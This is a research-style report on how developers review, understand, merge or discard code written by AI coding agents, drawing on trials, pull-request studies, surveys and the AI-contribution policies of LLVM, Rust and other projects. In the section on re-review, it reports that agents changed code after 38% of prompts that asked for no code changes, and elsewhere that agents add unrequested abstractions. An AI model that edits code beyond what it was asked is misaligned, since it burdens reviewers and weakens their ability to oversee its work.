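Developers seem more willing to discard shorter pieces of code. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analysed 53,600 edits to code completions, the suggestions an editor offers as someone types. It found that developers mostly either kept a completion with few changes or removed it entirely. This fits the earlier model of effort, because replacing a short suggestion requires little reading.

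### METR's trial and its successor

Developers rejected AI-written code much more often in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Experienced developers worked on open-source projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. When they used Cursor, the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's attempts. When they rejected an attempt, they tried a different prompt or gave up and reverted the changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting everything and writing the code by hand.

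All the developers reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters said they read every line. Yet in recordings of 44 tasks, they spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. At a reading speed of 300 lines an hour, that is enough time to read 27 lines per hour of work. They may have had little code to review, or they may have read it faster or less completely than they remembered.

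This trial and Kumar's study got different results partly because they counted different things. A request for a correction doesn't show whether the developer accepted or rejected the change. METR's developers were also free to stop using the AI, while Kumar's were told to keep using it. Neither 10% nor 56% is a reliable estimate of how often developers discard agents' code.

Both figures also apply to tools that are now old. The trial's best-known result is that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) explains why it could not simply repeat the trial. Its second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers. In the raw results, AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both results are consistent with no effect.

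METR considers these estimates unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran agents while working on something else, which made their hours hard to measure. METR is changing the design and is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, as well as trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

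One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This reluctance matters for the rule because a developer who can't explain AI-written code may have to rewrite it by hand. Developers who feel this way have another reason to judge their own explanations leniently.

### Pull requests that projects refuse

Several studies published in 2026 draw on a much larger sample, AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that agents created on GitHub between January and August 2025. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, used the part of it that covers projects bookmarked ("starred") by at least 100 GitHub users. They counted a pull request as rejected if someone closed it without merging it.

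| Who wrote the pull request | Closed pull requests | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 14% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 25% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 29% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 45% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 45% |
| People | 6,149 | 17% |

About 23% of the agents' pull requests were rejected overall, but the rate depends on which pull requests researchers include. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied 9,799 pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars, chosen because people had commented on them, and 37% were rejected. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a rejection rate of 46% for fixes that agents proposed. For a fairer comparison with human work, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study of pull requests by the same people in the same projects, which found that projects merged those made with Claude Code less often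 than the others.

Projects rarely record poor understanding as a reason for rejecting pull requests from AI agents. Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 545 such rejected pull requests and found one that was refused because an AI had written it and nobody had reviewed or understood it well enough. Another eight were rejected because they were too large or complex to review. None of the 109 rejected human pull requests in the sample was rejected for either reason.

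Maintainers may reject code for lack of an explanation more often than these records show, because they gave no reason for 69% of the agents' rejected pull requests and 62% of the human ones. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) analyzed 600 rejected pull requests and found that the most common pattern (38%) was that reviewers had abandoned them. A reviewer who can't follow a change may well stop replying. The records also can't include developers who apply the rule to themselves, since they discard the code before opening a pull request.

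Rejection is also a poor measure of the code's quality. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejections and found clear failures by the agent, such as failing tests, in only 36%. Another 31% had causes such as duplicate work or inactivity. Devin, for example, closes its own inactive pull requests. The remaining rejections had no visible reason.

Merged pull requests provide little more evidence of whether reviewers understood the code. In a sample of 364, 79% were merged without any visible round of feedback and revision, and without a reviewer adding changes. The reviewers may still have understood these changes perfectly.

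### What developers say they understand

Researchers can use surveys to ask developers directly about understanding. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 users of coding agents about their habits in August and September 2026. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sponsored it, sells AI code review, so it benefits if readers conclude that people can't keep up with reviewing by themselves.

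| What respondents reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| When reviewing, they focus on understanding the approach behind a change | 53% | *From Delegation to Action Approval* |
| They carefully review most or all agent-written code | 52% | *From Delegation to Action Approval* |
| Line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents | 69% | *From Delegation to Action Approval* |
| They sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long | 50% | *From Delegation to Action Approval* |
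| Developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging | 82% | Kerner |
| They understand the intent of the code but not every detail | 58% | Kerner |
| They are very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% | Kerner |

The answers depend a good deal on the wording. Both figures concern reviewing "most or all" of the code, but the 52% covers people who say they personally do it carefully, while the 82% covers any manual review by developers, which could include a quick skim.

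The 26% is also easy to misread because it leaves out developers who are only fairly confident and compares AI-written code with human-written code, which reviewers don't always understand either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a 2013 study, done long before coding agents, in which understanding the change was the hardest part of review. A developer could be very confident that they understand both kinds of code equally well and still be unable to explain either.

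The 58% who said they know the code's intent but not every detail would fail Willison's strict version of the rule, though they might pass a looser version that asks only for the purpose. Another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. If these were alternative answers to one question, as they seem to be, more than two thirds of respondents approve code that the strict version would require them to study, rewrite or discard.

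Half the developers in the other survey admitted to something similar. The statement they agreed with included a reason for the act, so developers who approve poorly understood code because of a deadline might have disagreed with it. The word "sometimes" in the statement could also mean anything from once a year to every day. Developers who felt pressure to keep up with others, or who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, were somewhat more likely to agree, but these links were weak. In the same survey, 46% worried about having to answer for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

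Surveys measure intentions better than behaviour. The 53% who said they focus on understanding the approach were reporting what they try to do, and nobody checked whether they succeed. Even honest answers are hard to get. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, submissions that failed attention checks, and a large number completed implausibly fast.

Some developers avoid the problem by choosing when to use an agent. In the same survey, 51% said they work without one when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers, who on average felt they had to modify the agent's code about half the time. These developers were recruited through AI-related projects on GitHub, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

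### How people come to approve code they can't explain

Interviews are a better source of reasons, though they can't establish how common those reasons are. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Several participants described feeling distant from code they had not written. One said their understanding of it was "very surface level" and recalled spending quite a while working out how to make a very small change, something like a font size. Another compared reading it to reading someone else's handwriting. Oertel's participants had more trouble with AI-assisted code than with their own, even in a single short method. An agent working across many files gives developers much more unfamiliar code.

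When a developer asks for a fix, the agent may also change code that was fine, so the developer has to review everything again. The developers in Kumar's study asked for about two corrections per issue, and the agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that had not requested any code changes. If the payment developer reads 300 lines an hour, the 600-line diff takes two hours to read once, and six if they reread all of it after each of two fixes.

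Saving each version would let the developer read only the changes since the last one, but they would still have to work out how the new lines affect the old ones. The fix may make a previously correct explanation wrong, and a developer who remembers understanding the code is unlikely to feel a need to check.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers using several shortcuts instead of full review. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. A developer could use all of these shortcuts and still accept the sixty lines in the payment code. The plan's mention of reference numbers would make sense, the tests would pass, and the summary might contain nothing strange.

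When developers didn't know the technology, they tended to trust the agent. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but they didn't know enough to judge the code. They might have noticed this if they had been required to explain how the code would behave under different conditions.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex for people to follow fully. That is reasonable for a prototype, and one interviewee was happy to let an agent "run wild" on code meant only for a demonstration. But another read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues made decisions in meetings that required knowing exactly how the code worked. This developer expected questions from other people, which is a stronger incentive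 to understand the code than a private promise.

### Comprehension debt

In the interviews by Lyu and colleagues, developers often knew that they didn't understand the code and merged it anyway. The researchers spoke to 20 people at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, and then surveyed 80 others. All the participants build agents for software engineering, and most of the interviewees also use such agents every day.

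Comprehension debt builds up because developers have no immediate reason to stop when code works. One interviewee described running the code and moving on if it worked, only to find later that they did not know how to begin restructuring it. Another knew there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt they had to keep going. Lyu and colleagues distinguish this from an unnoticed gap in knowledge. These developers had noticed the gap, so they needed time, or permission to deliver later, and a better test of their understanding would not have helped them much.

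The reported volume of code explains some of the pressure. One interviewee said that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines and now contain 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" on reading them. It isn't clear how many people's commits this covers, but reading them all would take one person most of a working week or more, as in the earlier example.

At another organisation, AI-generated code had grown from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month. At 300 lines an hour, about seven people working full-time could have read the earlier amount, while the projected amount would require more than 300 people. These figures come from two interviewees, one figure is a forecast, and the second interviewee could not say what the additional code was worth. The figures are probably higher than at most companies because the interviewees work on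 coding agents.

Interviewees also complained that agents tend to add conditions to long functions instead of reorganising them, and leave old versions behind. One found the same thousand lines in two places, along with an unused function. Readers then had to understand both versions. Developers give agents vague requirements and get back a large, plausible program before they have decided what they want. It is hard to explain why code works as it does when the agent made a choice the developer never considered, such as the ten-minute limit in the payment code.

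Reviewing the code often falls to someone other than the person who used the agent. One interviewee reported a backlog of pull requests because colleagues produced changes quickly but did not review them all. Another thought the person who submits the code should do more of the checking.

When a bug appears in code they don't understand, some teams have an AI agent diagnose and fix it, then run regression tests to check that existing features still work. Only 54% of the surveyed practitioners who rated this approach considered it effective, the lowest score among the 12 practices in the study. Lyu and colleagues point out that the team still doesn't understand the code afterward and becomes more dependent on AI.

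One interviewee made a more radical proposal: keep the specifications, tests and infrastructure, and have an agent regenerate the code when needed. About 67% of respondents rated this idea effective, though it is still mostly an idea. It would make discarding code routine, whether or not anyone could explain it. As with proofs, somebody would still have to understand the specifications.

Other developers try to understand the design before the agent writes any code. *The Work Behind Delegation* includes an analysis of 102 Reddit discussions, in which keeping up with the agent's work was one of three recurring demands on developers. One person outlined the program in pseudocode, an informal mixture of code and English, and had the agent fill it in, which they said ensured that they knew the design. Another developer still wrote the difficult architectural parts by hand. The researchers had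 picked threads with an unusual amount of talk about supervision, so these habits may be rarer elsewhere.

There is some evidence that working in smaller steps also produces better results. The developers in Kumar's study resolved 83% of the issues they divided into steps, but only 38% of those they handed to the agent whole. The study covered few issues and the developers chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect which issues were easier to divide. The developers who worked in steps also read existing code by hand on 83% of their issues, compared with 60% for the others, so they probably knew more about the program before they judged the agent's changes.

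## Open-source projects that refuse code its contributor cannot explain

Developers who merge code they don't understand mostly deal with the consequences themselves, along with their colleagues, but if they send it to an open-source project, volunteers they may never have met have to do that work. Many projects now have written policies on AI, and some refuse changes that the contributor cannot explain.

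### Why effort no longer filters contributions

Until recently, a stranger who sent a project a polished, well-tested pull request had probably worked hard on it and understood it. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) describes how the developers of the Rust programming language relied on this. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind coding agents.) They were reluctant to close pull requests because somebody had worked hard on them, and they took each one as a sign that the contributor might want to join the project and learn.

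*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) treats this effort as a signal that the code was worth reviewing and that a newcomer was worth teaching even if the code was weak. AI weakens the signal on both counts because it can produce the code, the tests, the description and the replies to reviewers.

The effort of writing code also limited the number of contributions. Kleckner (2026), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, notes that open-source projects have often received nuisance contributions such as typo corrections. But LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, had not needed a firm policy against them before AI tools arrived. Reviewers remain scarce. Rust's main repository had 1,281 open pull requests in August 2026, and Nelson writes that the project has long had more people who want to write code than people willing to review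 it.

An invented example shows why the filter matters. Suppose a review takes two hours and a useful pull request saves the maintainers six hours of work. If half of all pull requests are useful, reviewing ten takes 20 hours and saves 30. If only one in five is useful, reviewing ten still takes 20 hours but saves only 12, and the project would do better to read none of them. The maintainers therefore need a way to tell which pull requests deserve a review before reviewing them.

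LLVM calls unreviewed AI output sent to maintainers an "extractive contribution" because it extracts design and code review from them. Its golden rule, which follows Eghbal's comparison of effort and benefit, is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort reviewers spend on it.

This does not strictly test understanding, because a contributor might explain a change perfectly and still have sent something too large or too trivial to be worth reading. LLVM also gives an example of a valuable pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether compiler optimisations preserve a program's meaning. Understanding matters to LLVM largely because a contributor who understands a change can check more of it and leave less to the reviewer.

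### The reasons projects give

Robles and German studied the policies of 209 projects, of which 42 prohibited AI contributions and 34 regulated them. Among the projects with bans, 34 cited the burden on maintainers, 33 cited code quality and 24 cited copyright. Eight objected on ethical grounds, such as the treatment of low-paid workers who label training data or the energy AI uses. All 34 regulating projects wanted contributors to understand their code, which is less surprising given that Robles and German describe regulated policies as ones that accept AI on condition that the contributor understands the result.

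Requiring an explanation addresses only some of these concerns. It can reduce reviewers' workload and perhaps improve quality, but a contributor can explain every line of code that an AI copied from a program with an incompatible licence. Projects that worry mainly about copyright or ethics therefore have little reason to choose an explanation rule over a ban.

Robles and German chose projects for their variety, so their figures don't show how common each position is. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) is a better guide. The researchers searched the 2,000 most popular active GitHub repositories, found AI policies in 245, and added those of 36 other well-known projects and organisations.

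| What the policy does | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussions | 27.8% |

The 67.3% covers every policy that required review, understanding, testing or something similar, which Hora and colleagues counted as high involvement. A project that only asks contributors to test their changes could therefore count the same as one that asks them to explain every line. The share of projects that refuse unexplained code must be lower, but Hora and colleagues do not report it. Most of the popular repositories had no AI policy that the researchers could find.

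### What contributors have to be able to do

The wording of the policies varies a good deal. The table compares five texts, including LLVM's policy and the *AI Policy* of Asterisk, which is open-source telephone software. The rule for Ghostty, Hashimoto's terminal program, appears in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), an earlier study of 118 policies. The other two texts are from Rust. One is the proposal RFC 3950, *Add contribution policy for AI-generated work* (traviscross, 2026), and the other is the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*.

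| Text | What it requires of contributors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Read and review everything, and be able to answer questions about it | Adopted |
| Asterisk | Understand every detail and be able to explain any fix, but flag parts they don't fully understand | Adopted |
| Ghostty | Explain, without AI, what the changes do and how they interact with the rest of the system | Adopted |
| Rust, RFC 3950 | Have reason to believe they understand the work, and be able to explain it to a reviewer | Closed by its author in May 2026 |
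| Rust, *LLM Usage Policy* | Commit to fully understanding the code, as the reviewer must too | Adopted by five teams in 2026 |

Ghostty's rule comes closest to requiring a full explanation, because contributors must explain the new lines and the rest of the system without help from AI. LLVM's is looser, but Kleckner chose it because a reviewer can apply it by asking a question. In *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, the discussion of his draft, he explained that he wanted to replace the vague idea of "owning the contribution" with something more explicit, and that contributors should never have to say "I don't know, an LLM did it."

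Under Asterisk's policy, contributors must understand every detail, and the project won't accept a fix they cannot explain. But if they don't fully understand some parts, they should comment on those parts and describe how they checked them. These rules seem contradictory, but they are consistent if contributors must be able to explain how the fix works and may admit to gaps in the details.

This could work well for the payment code. The developer could mark the sixty lines and write that they don't know why the reference numbers expire after ten minutes. A reviewer who knows the card company's system would then know where to look. A rule that allowed no gaps in understanding would give the same developer a reason to keep quiet. The Rust Project's *Proposal*, a draft for Rust reviewers, likewise let contributors be less than fully confident as long as they stated their doubts on the pull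 request. However, this approach misses any gaps that contributors don't notice.

### Rust's proposal and Rust's policy

RFC 3950 would have applied to the whole Rust project. Besides the two requirements in the table, it would have barred people from submitting AI-generated work that they had not helped create or had not checked carefully, and from feeding a reviewer's questions to an AI and passing the output straight back. Its author opened it in April 2026 and closed it in May, so it never took effect. Rust's moderators stressed that this was the author's choice, not the project's. *Project-wide LLM policy* (clarfonthey, 2026), a separate proposal for the whole project, was already open by then, but in August Nelson was still arguing that Rust needed a project-wide policy.

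RFC 3950 defined understanding as having a correct mental model of what something is for and how it works. But it required contributors only to have good reason to believe they understood, and they were "allowed to be wrong". Clarfonthey objected that this might excuse people for being clueless. The objection is a good one because people readily overrate their own understanding, although the proposal also required contributors to explain the work to a reviewer.

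Clarfonthey preferred that the requirement depend on the change. Someone chasing a bug that occurs only on certain Windows machines might reasonably try things until one works, but someone rewriting code to make it faster should know why it is faster, or at least have measurements.

The policy that Rust did adopt covers only its main repository, and only the five teams that ratified it. It treats AI-written code as an experiment. Before opening a pull request, the author must find a reviewer willing to look at AI-written code. They must disclose the AI's role and write tests, even when that is hard. They must normally avoid code where a mistake could break Rust's safety guarantees. If more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week period are AI-written, the teams stop merging AI-written ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below half.

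The Rust Project's guidance for reviewers, *Reviewing with LLMs*, suggests keeping AI-written code out of parts of the compiler "where wrong code does not look wrong". That seems wise, since Dissanayake's participants missed most silent defects even in short functions. It also means the project does not rely on understanding alone where a fault would do the most harm.

The policy barely limits a use of AI that resembles discarding. A contributor may have an AI generate possible solutions, learn from them, and then write their own code from scratch without telling anyone they used AI. Brasil and Hashimoto also learned from code they threw away, but both then had an agent write the replacement.

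### How reviewers test understanding

Under Rust's guidance, reviewers should not do the contributor's work. When a pull request is borderline, they can ask the contributor to reproduce the bug, explain the change in their own words, identify edge cases, or add or justify tests. These requests test different things. Reproducing the bug shows that the contributor knows what was wrong, which someone can miss even if they can explain the new code line by line. Asking for edge cases comes closest to asking how the code would behave if something changed.

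Reviewers don't have to do all this for every pull request. If one has no tests or clearly takes the wrong approach, a Rust reviewer can skim it and send it back or close it. At LLVM, a maintainer pastes a standard reply to ask why the change is worth reviewing. If the contributor doesn't improve the change enough, moderators can lock the conversation. LLVM concedes that nobody can weigh a change's costs and benefits objectively, and leaves the judgement to the maintainers.

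Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions in the 281 policies they studied. The most common was closing pull requests with little or no review (91, or 48.4% of the countermeasures), followed by banning users (39) and disallowing fully autonomous agents (26). At most about a third of the policies therefore included the most common countermeasure.

A harsher penalty calls for a more accurate test. A contributor whose pull request is wrongly closed can usually explain themselves and try again, but a ban is much more serious. This was one reason traviscross gave up on RFC 3950, which would have let moderators ban people. He was willing to accept some guesswork when the only consequence was a closed pull request. One experienced reviewer in the discussion doubted that reviewers can reliably tell whether someone has taken care, especially when an AI has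 helped.

Outward signs don't help reviewers much for long. Rust's guidance lists signs such as descriptions that don't match the code and contributors who report running "git diff --check", which mainly checks for stray spaces. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, the public discussion of the new rules, one person joked that this secret was out and reviewers would need another signal.

### Answers relayed from an AI

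Contributors who cannot answer a reviewer's question can give it to an AI and paste the reply. One participant in the LLVM discussion thought this was essentially the same as saying that an LLM did it, except that it wastes far more of the reviewer's time. Nelson similarly complains that reviewers who wanted an AI's opinion could have asked for one themselves. Even if the pasted answer is correct, the reviewer can't tell from it whether the contributor could fix the code later.

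Rust's teams ban comments that an AI originally wrote, unless the contributor clearly marks the AI's words and the comment makes sense without them. Many projects also have separate rules for code and conversation. Robles and German found that NumPy, SciPy and several others permit disclosed AI-written code but not AI-written bug reports. They argue that tests can expose faulty code, whereas a report of a nonexistent bug looks real until someone has tried to reproduce it.

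A ban on relaying an AI's answers is hard to enforce. Reviewers can spot a reply that doesn't fit the code, but they can't distinguish a good relayed reply from one written by a contributor who understands the code. As AI explanations improve, written answers may stop being a useful signal of understanding, as polished code already has. Instructions alone won't prevent relaying, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilot studies.

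Rust's teams know they can't enforce parts of their policy and don't expect to catch every violation. They want to make people choose between following the rules and knowingly breaking them. The Rust Project's pull request template has a checkbox for contributors to state whether they used an LLM to create the change. Lying about this can eventually lead to a ban, while reviewers usually deal with other breaches by asking for corrections or closing the pull request. Moderators still have to find out who lied, but they no longer have to judge how well a contributor understood the code before acting.

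Requiring contributors to find a reviewer in advance may do more to discourage relaying, because a contributor who discusses the problem with a reviewer has to think about it before there is any code to explain. But that conversation usually takes place in writing, so an AI could write the contributor's side of it too.

### Newcomers and people writing in a second language

New contributors are likely to find these rules hardest to meet, because they know the code least. LLVM advises them to start with small changes that they can fully understand. It also bans AI on issues labelled "good first issue", which are simple tasks for beginners to learn from. Robles and German found rules protecting such tasks in six of their 209 projects. Only 17 projects explicitly treated new and regular contributors differently. Five, including Ghostty, exempt their own maintainers from their strict rules on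 AI.

Projects have a reason to refuse such code beyond its quality. Reviewing a newcomer's first contribution often takes longer than the change is worth, but maintainers do it because some newcomers will eventually become maintainers. If an AI does the work and answers the questions, the newcomer may learn little and the project may never recover the time spent on review.

LLVM's developers argued about this in *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*. The discussion began after a newcomer wrote elsewhere that their AI-written code for LLVM was "of terrible quality" and that their latest pull request had drawn more than 100 comments. The person who started the thread saw a conflict between LLVM's code of conduct, which asks for patience with newcomers, and its acceptance of AI-written code. Another participant argued that even a useful discovery by an AI tool might not be a gain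 for LLVM if developers could have spent the time on something better. The number of comments doesn't show whether the review was worthwhile, because the newcomer may have learned a lot from them.

People writing in a second language can fail an explanation test even though they understand the code, as some of Lehtinen's students did. They also have a good reason to use AI for the explanation itself. LLVM recommends that contributors write their own descriptions but lets them use tools for translation and copy-editing. Rust welcomes messages in other languages and always allows people to post a disclosed machine translation alongside the original. It discourages posting only the translation, because this can introduce misunderstandings. The earlier draft for Rust reviewers was harsher. It counted needlessly wordy text against a pull request even if the author had used AI to overcome a language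 barrier.

RFC 3950 warned of another risk, that reviewers would be more likely to reject work that merely sounded AI-written. The policy Rust adopted tells reviewers that "style is not evidence", because people who speak English as a second language, neurodivergent people and people who over-explain are the most likely to face accusations. Reviewers testing a contributor's understanding should probably prefer a clumsy but specific answer to a fluent one.

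### Objections from both sides

Some LLVM developers thought the policy was too strict. One wanted a defined way to approve exceptions for AI tools that handle small, routine maintenance jobs, with a trial period in which people checked every change. Others replied that reviewers were struggling with contributors who didn't understand their own pull requests, and that LLVM shouldn't delay a remedy for the sake of hypothetical tools when it could add exceptions later. LLVM has since approved an exception for a bot that uses AI to help maintain some of the project's build files, so exceptions were needed but could wait.

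Others thought the policy too lenient. DevClass, a news site for developers, quoted one person who felt that a permissive policy "betrays the duty of care we have to our users" and another who wanted to disallow AI altogether. The objection has some merit, because contributors can explain code accurately and still miss a fault in it. Under a ban, reviewers also don't have to judge whether a contributor understands the code. But a ban relies just as much on contributors being honest, since someone who would lie about understanding the code might also lie about whether AI wrote it.

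LLVM settled on a compromise partly because its members disagreed. According to a summary of feedback in the earlier thread, several people wanted a complete ban, while a sizeable group wanted a moderate policy that the project could defend in practice. In a show of hands at a developers' meeting, most people were interested in using AI to get more done, though Kleckner acknowledged that attendees may not be typical.

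Developers also disagree about whether AI-written code should be labelled. *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality* includes the argument that people who label code as AI-written may feel that it isn't really theirs and expect reviewers to fix the AI's mistakes. That would defeat the purpose of requiring contributors to explain their code. LLVM requires labels for substantial AI content, but it also states that the contributor is always the author and is fully accountable. In the debate over RFC 3950, traviscross cited research in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. Another developer replied that people react even worse when they discover undisclosed use.

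Rust's policy drew a different complaint from a contributor who had made more than 100 pull requests to the project over more than a decade. He thought it treated AI-assisted work as inferior regardless of its merits, and he resented being sent to a channel for mentoring. Someone replied that he had managed without AI for most of that time and could do so again while Rust ran its experiment. That doesn't really answer his complaint. If understanding were all that mattered, a contributor who could explain his code would need no extra conditions. The policy goes well beyond requiring explanations because Rust's teams also want to limit how much of the codebase AI writes and to protect reviewers who dislike reading its output.

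### Whether the policies change anything

A written policy shows what a project's maintainers want from contributors, but not whether contributors comply or whether the code has improved. Hora and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which most projects departed from their own prescribed contribution process, and they leave the question of whether people follow AI policies to future research.

The refused pull requests that Nakashima's team read can't be used to answer the question either, because those records end in August 2025 and most policies are newer. Hora and colleagues traced the history of 92 separate AI policy files, 84 of which were created in 2026. Maintainers had revised about half of the files by the time of the study. In one revision, maintainers began to require proof that AI-assisted changes work, which suggests that they wanted more than an explanation.

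*Making AI Visible, Not Vanished*, a 2026 study of 385 policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, comes closest to a before-and-after measurement. As Hora and colleagues summarise it, projects that adopted a policy gained more engagement from maintainers, more disclosure of AI use and richer discussions during review. These changes concern how people review code and don't show that the code had fewer faults. More disclosure is also unsurprising, since many policies require it. Projects may adopt a policy just as their maintainers start paying closer attention to AI, and that attention could produce some of the same changes without a policy.

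Rust may provide better evidence. Its teams label AI-assisted pull requests and plan to look at whether the people who send them do useful work, learn and come back. Researchers could use the same labels to compare how often Rust reverts AI-assisted and other changes. But the labelled changes must have tests and mostly avoid the riskiest code, so a lower revert rate might have little to do with how well anyone understood the code.

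## Case reports from people and teams who apply, loosen or do without the practice

Few teams can yet say whether their written rules have improved their code, but several developers and teams have described how they decide which AI-written code to keep. One discards most first attempts, while another runs a healthcare platform that she could not have written herself. Most of these accounts come from people describing their own work, and people rarely publicise arrangements that embarrassed them, so the accounts are better evidence of how these arrangements operate than of their results.

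### A programmer who usually starts over

Vinicius Brasil has his agent plan before it writes any code, divides big tasks into phases and keeps changes small. He still feels overloaded when he reviews code for a problem he hasn't thought through himself, and more often than not he rejects all of it and starts again.

Brasil rejects code on five grounds, and being unable to explain the approach is only one of them. He also rejects a diff that is bigger than the problem, abstractions that nobody has shown to be necessary, code that works but makes the wider system harder to reason about, and output that he notices he trusts more than his own understanding. A developer could explain a piece of code perfectly and still reject it for some of these reasons. For instance, the payment agent might build a general framework for retrying every kind of request when the shop only needs to retry payments.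 Brasil's habit is therefore stricter than the rule, and his rejections don't show how often he is unable to explain an agent's code.

The second attempt benefits from what he learned during the first. Before he used agents, he could spend days exploring the codebase, comparing solutions and experimenting, and by the time he opened a pull request he could easily explain each change to his colleagues. An agent lets him skip that stage, but struggling with its first diff seems to restore some of it. He admits that big tasks still take him days, so the agent may have saved him much less time on them than its speed suggests.

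Under this arrangement, Brasil has to understand the problem, the approach and its effect on the rest of the system. He doesn't rely on automated tests alone, because a bad solution can pass them, and he wants projects to require human review alongside AI review. He gives no counts, times or fault rates, and nobody else can supply them, because code he never commits leaves no trace in the shared repository. A developer who works this way could log why each attempt was rejected, how much time it took and what the replacement did differently.

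### A programmer who stopped reading every line

A year after stating his golden rule, Simon Willison was leaving some of his production code unread. His example is an endpoint (an address on a web server) that runs a database query and returns the results. He is confident that Claude Code will get this right and add tests and documentation, so he doesn't check.

He could probably still explain such code, since he has 25 years' experience and has seen many endpoints like it. But an explanation is evidence about the code only if the developer has looked at it. Without looking, he would be explaining the code he expects the agent to have written, and might confidently describe a permission check that the agent had forgotten to include.

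He is reassured by a comparison with the large organisations where he worked as an engineering manager. If another team offered an image-resizing service, he would read its documentation and build his own features on it. He would look at its code only if he ran into bugs or poor performance. He has started to treat agents' code as the same kind of "semi-black box".

Comparing agent-written code to another team's image service is fair up to a point. No developer can explain all the code their program depends on, and a rule requiring this would forbid nearly all software. But the image team understands its service and can answer questions about it, and other teams that use it will report faults too. When Willison opens agent-written code he has never read, he may be the first person to look at it. An image service also has a documented interface, whereas an agent's changes may be scattered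 through his own program. The comparison works best for agent-written code with an equally clear boundary, such as a separate component that takes in an image and returns a smaller one.

Willison is also uneasy because an agent, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose by shipping bad code and can't be held accountable for it. He warns of the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing has gone wrong so far. Each time unread code turns out well, he becomes more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

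A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 3% of an agent's changes had a noticeable fault, a developer would still see 100 changes in a row without one about one time in 20. Silent defects don't interrupt the run, so the payment code would count as a success until the card company had a long outage.

Willison has come to value use more than tests or documentation, because an agent can now produce a project in half an hour that looks carefully made. He would rather have software that somebody has used every day for two weeks. This standard makes sense for anything that happens daily, but two weeks could easily pass without an outage that triggers the double charge.

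By August 2026 Willison sounded less guilty, and wrote that reading every line had never been the most effective way to check a change. He still gives some code much closer attention. After a user reported security problems in Datasette, his open-source tool for publishing data, he and Alex Garcia audited it with three AI models and spent almost a week on the fixes. For most of the faults, one person had tests written that exposed the problem and the other handled the fix. This made it less likely that one person's misunderstanding would end up in both the test and the fix.

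He has not published fault counts from before and after he stopped reading every line, so nobody can tell whether the change has harmed his users. The audit doesn't settle this either, because Datasette is years older than coding agents and people may have written the faulty code.

### How the Claude Code team decides who reads what

Willison decides for himself which code deserves his attention, while the Claude Code team at Anthropic has automated much of that decision, under far greater pressure. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day into the company's main repository in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. A chart reproduced in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) starts at around 1,000 on weekdays in January and peaks at 30,401 on 9 September. If each change had only 50 lines, reading 30,000 of them at 300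 lines an hour would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people. Claude Code has a separate repository, and Claude writes about 90% of its code.

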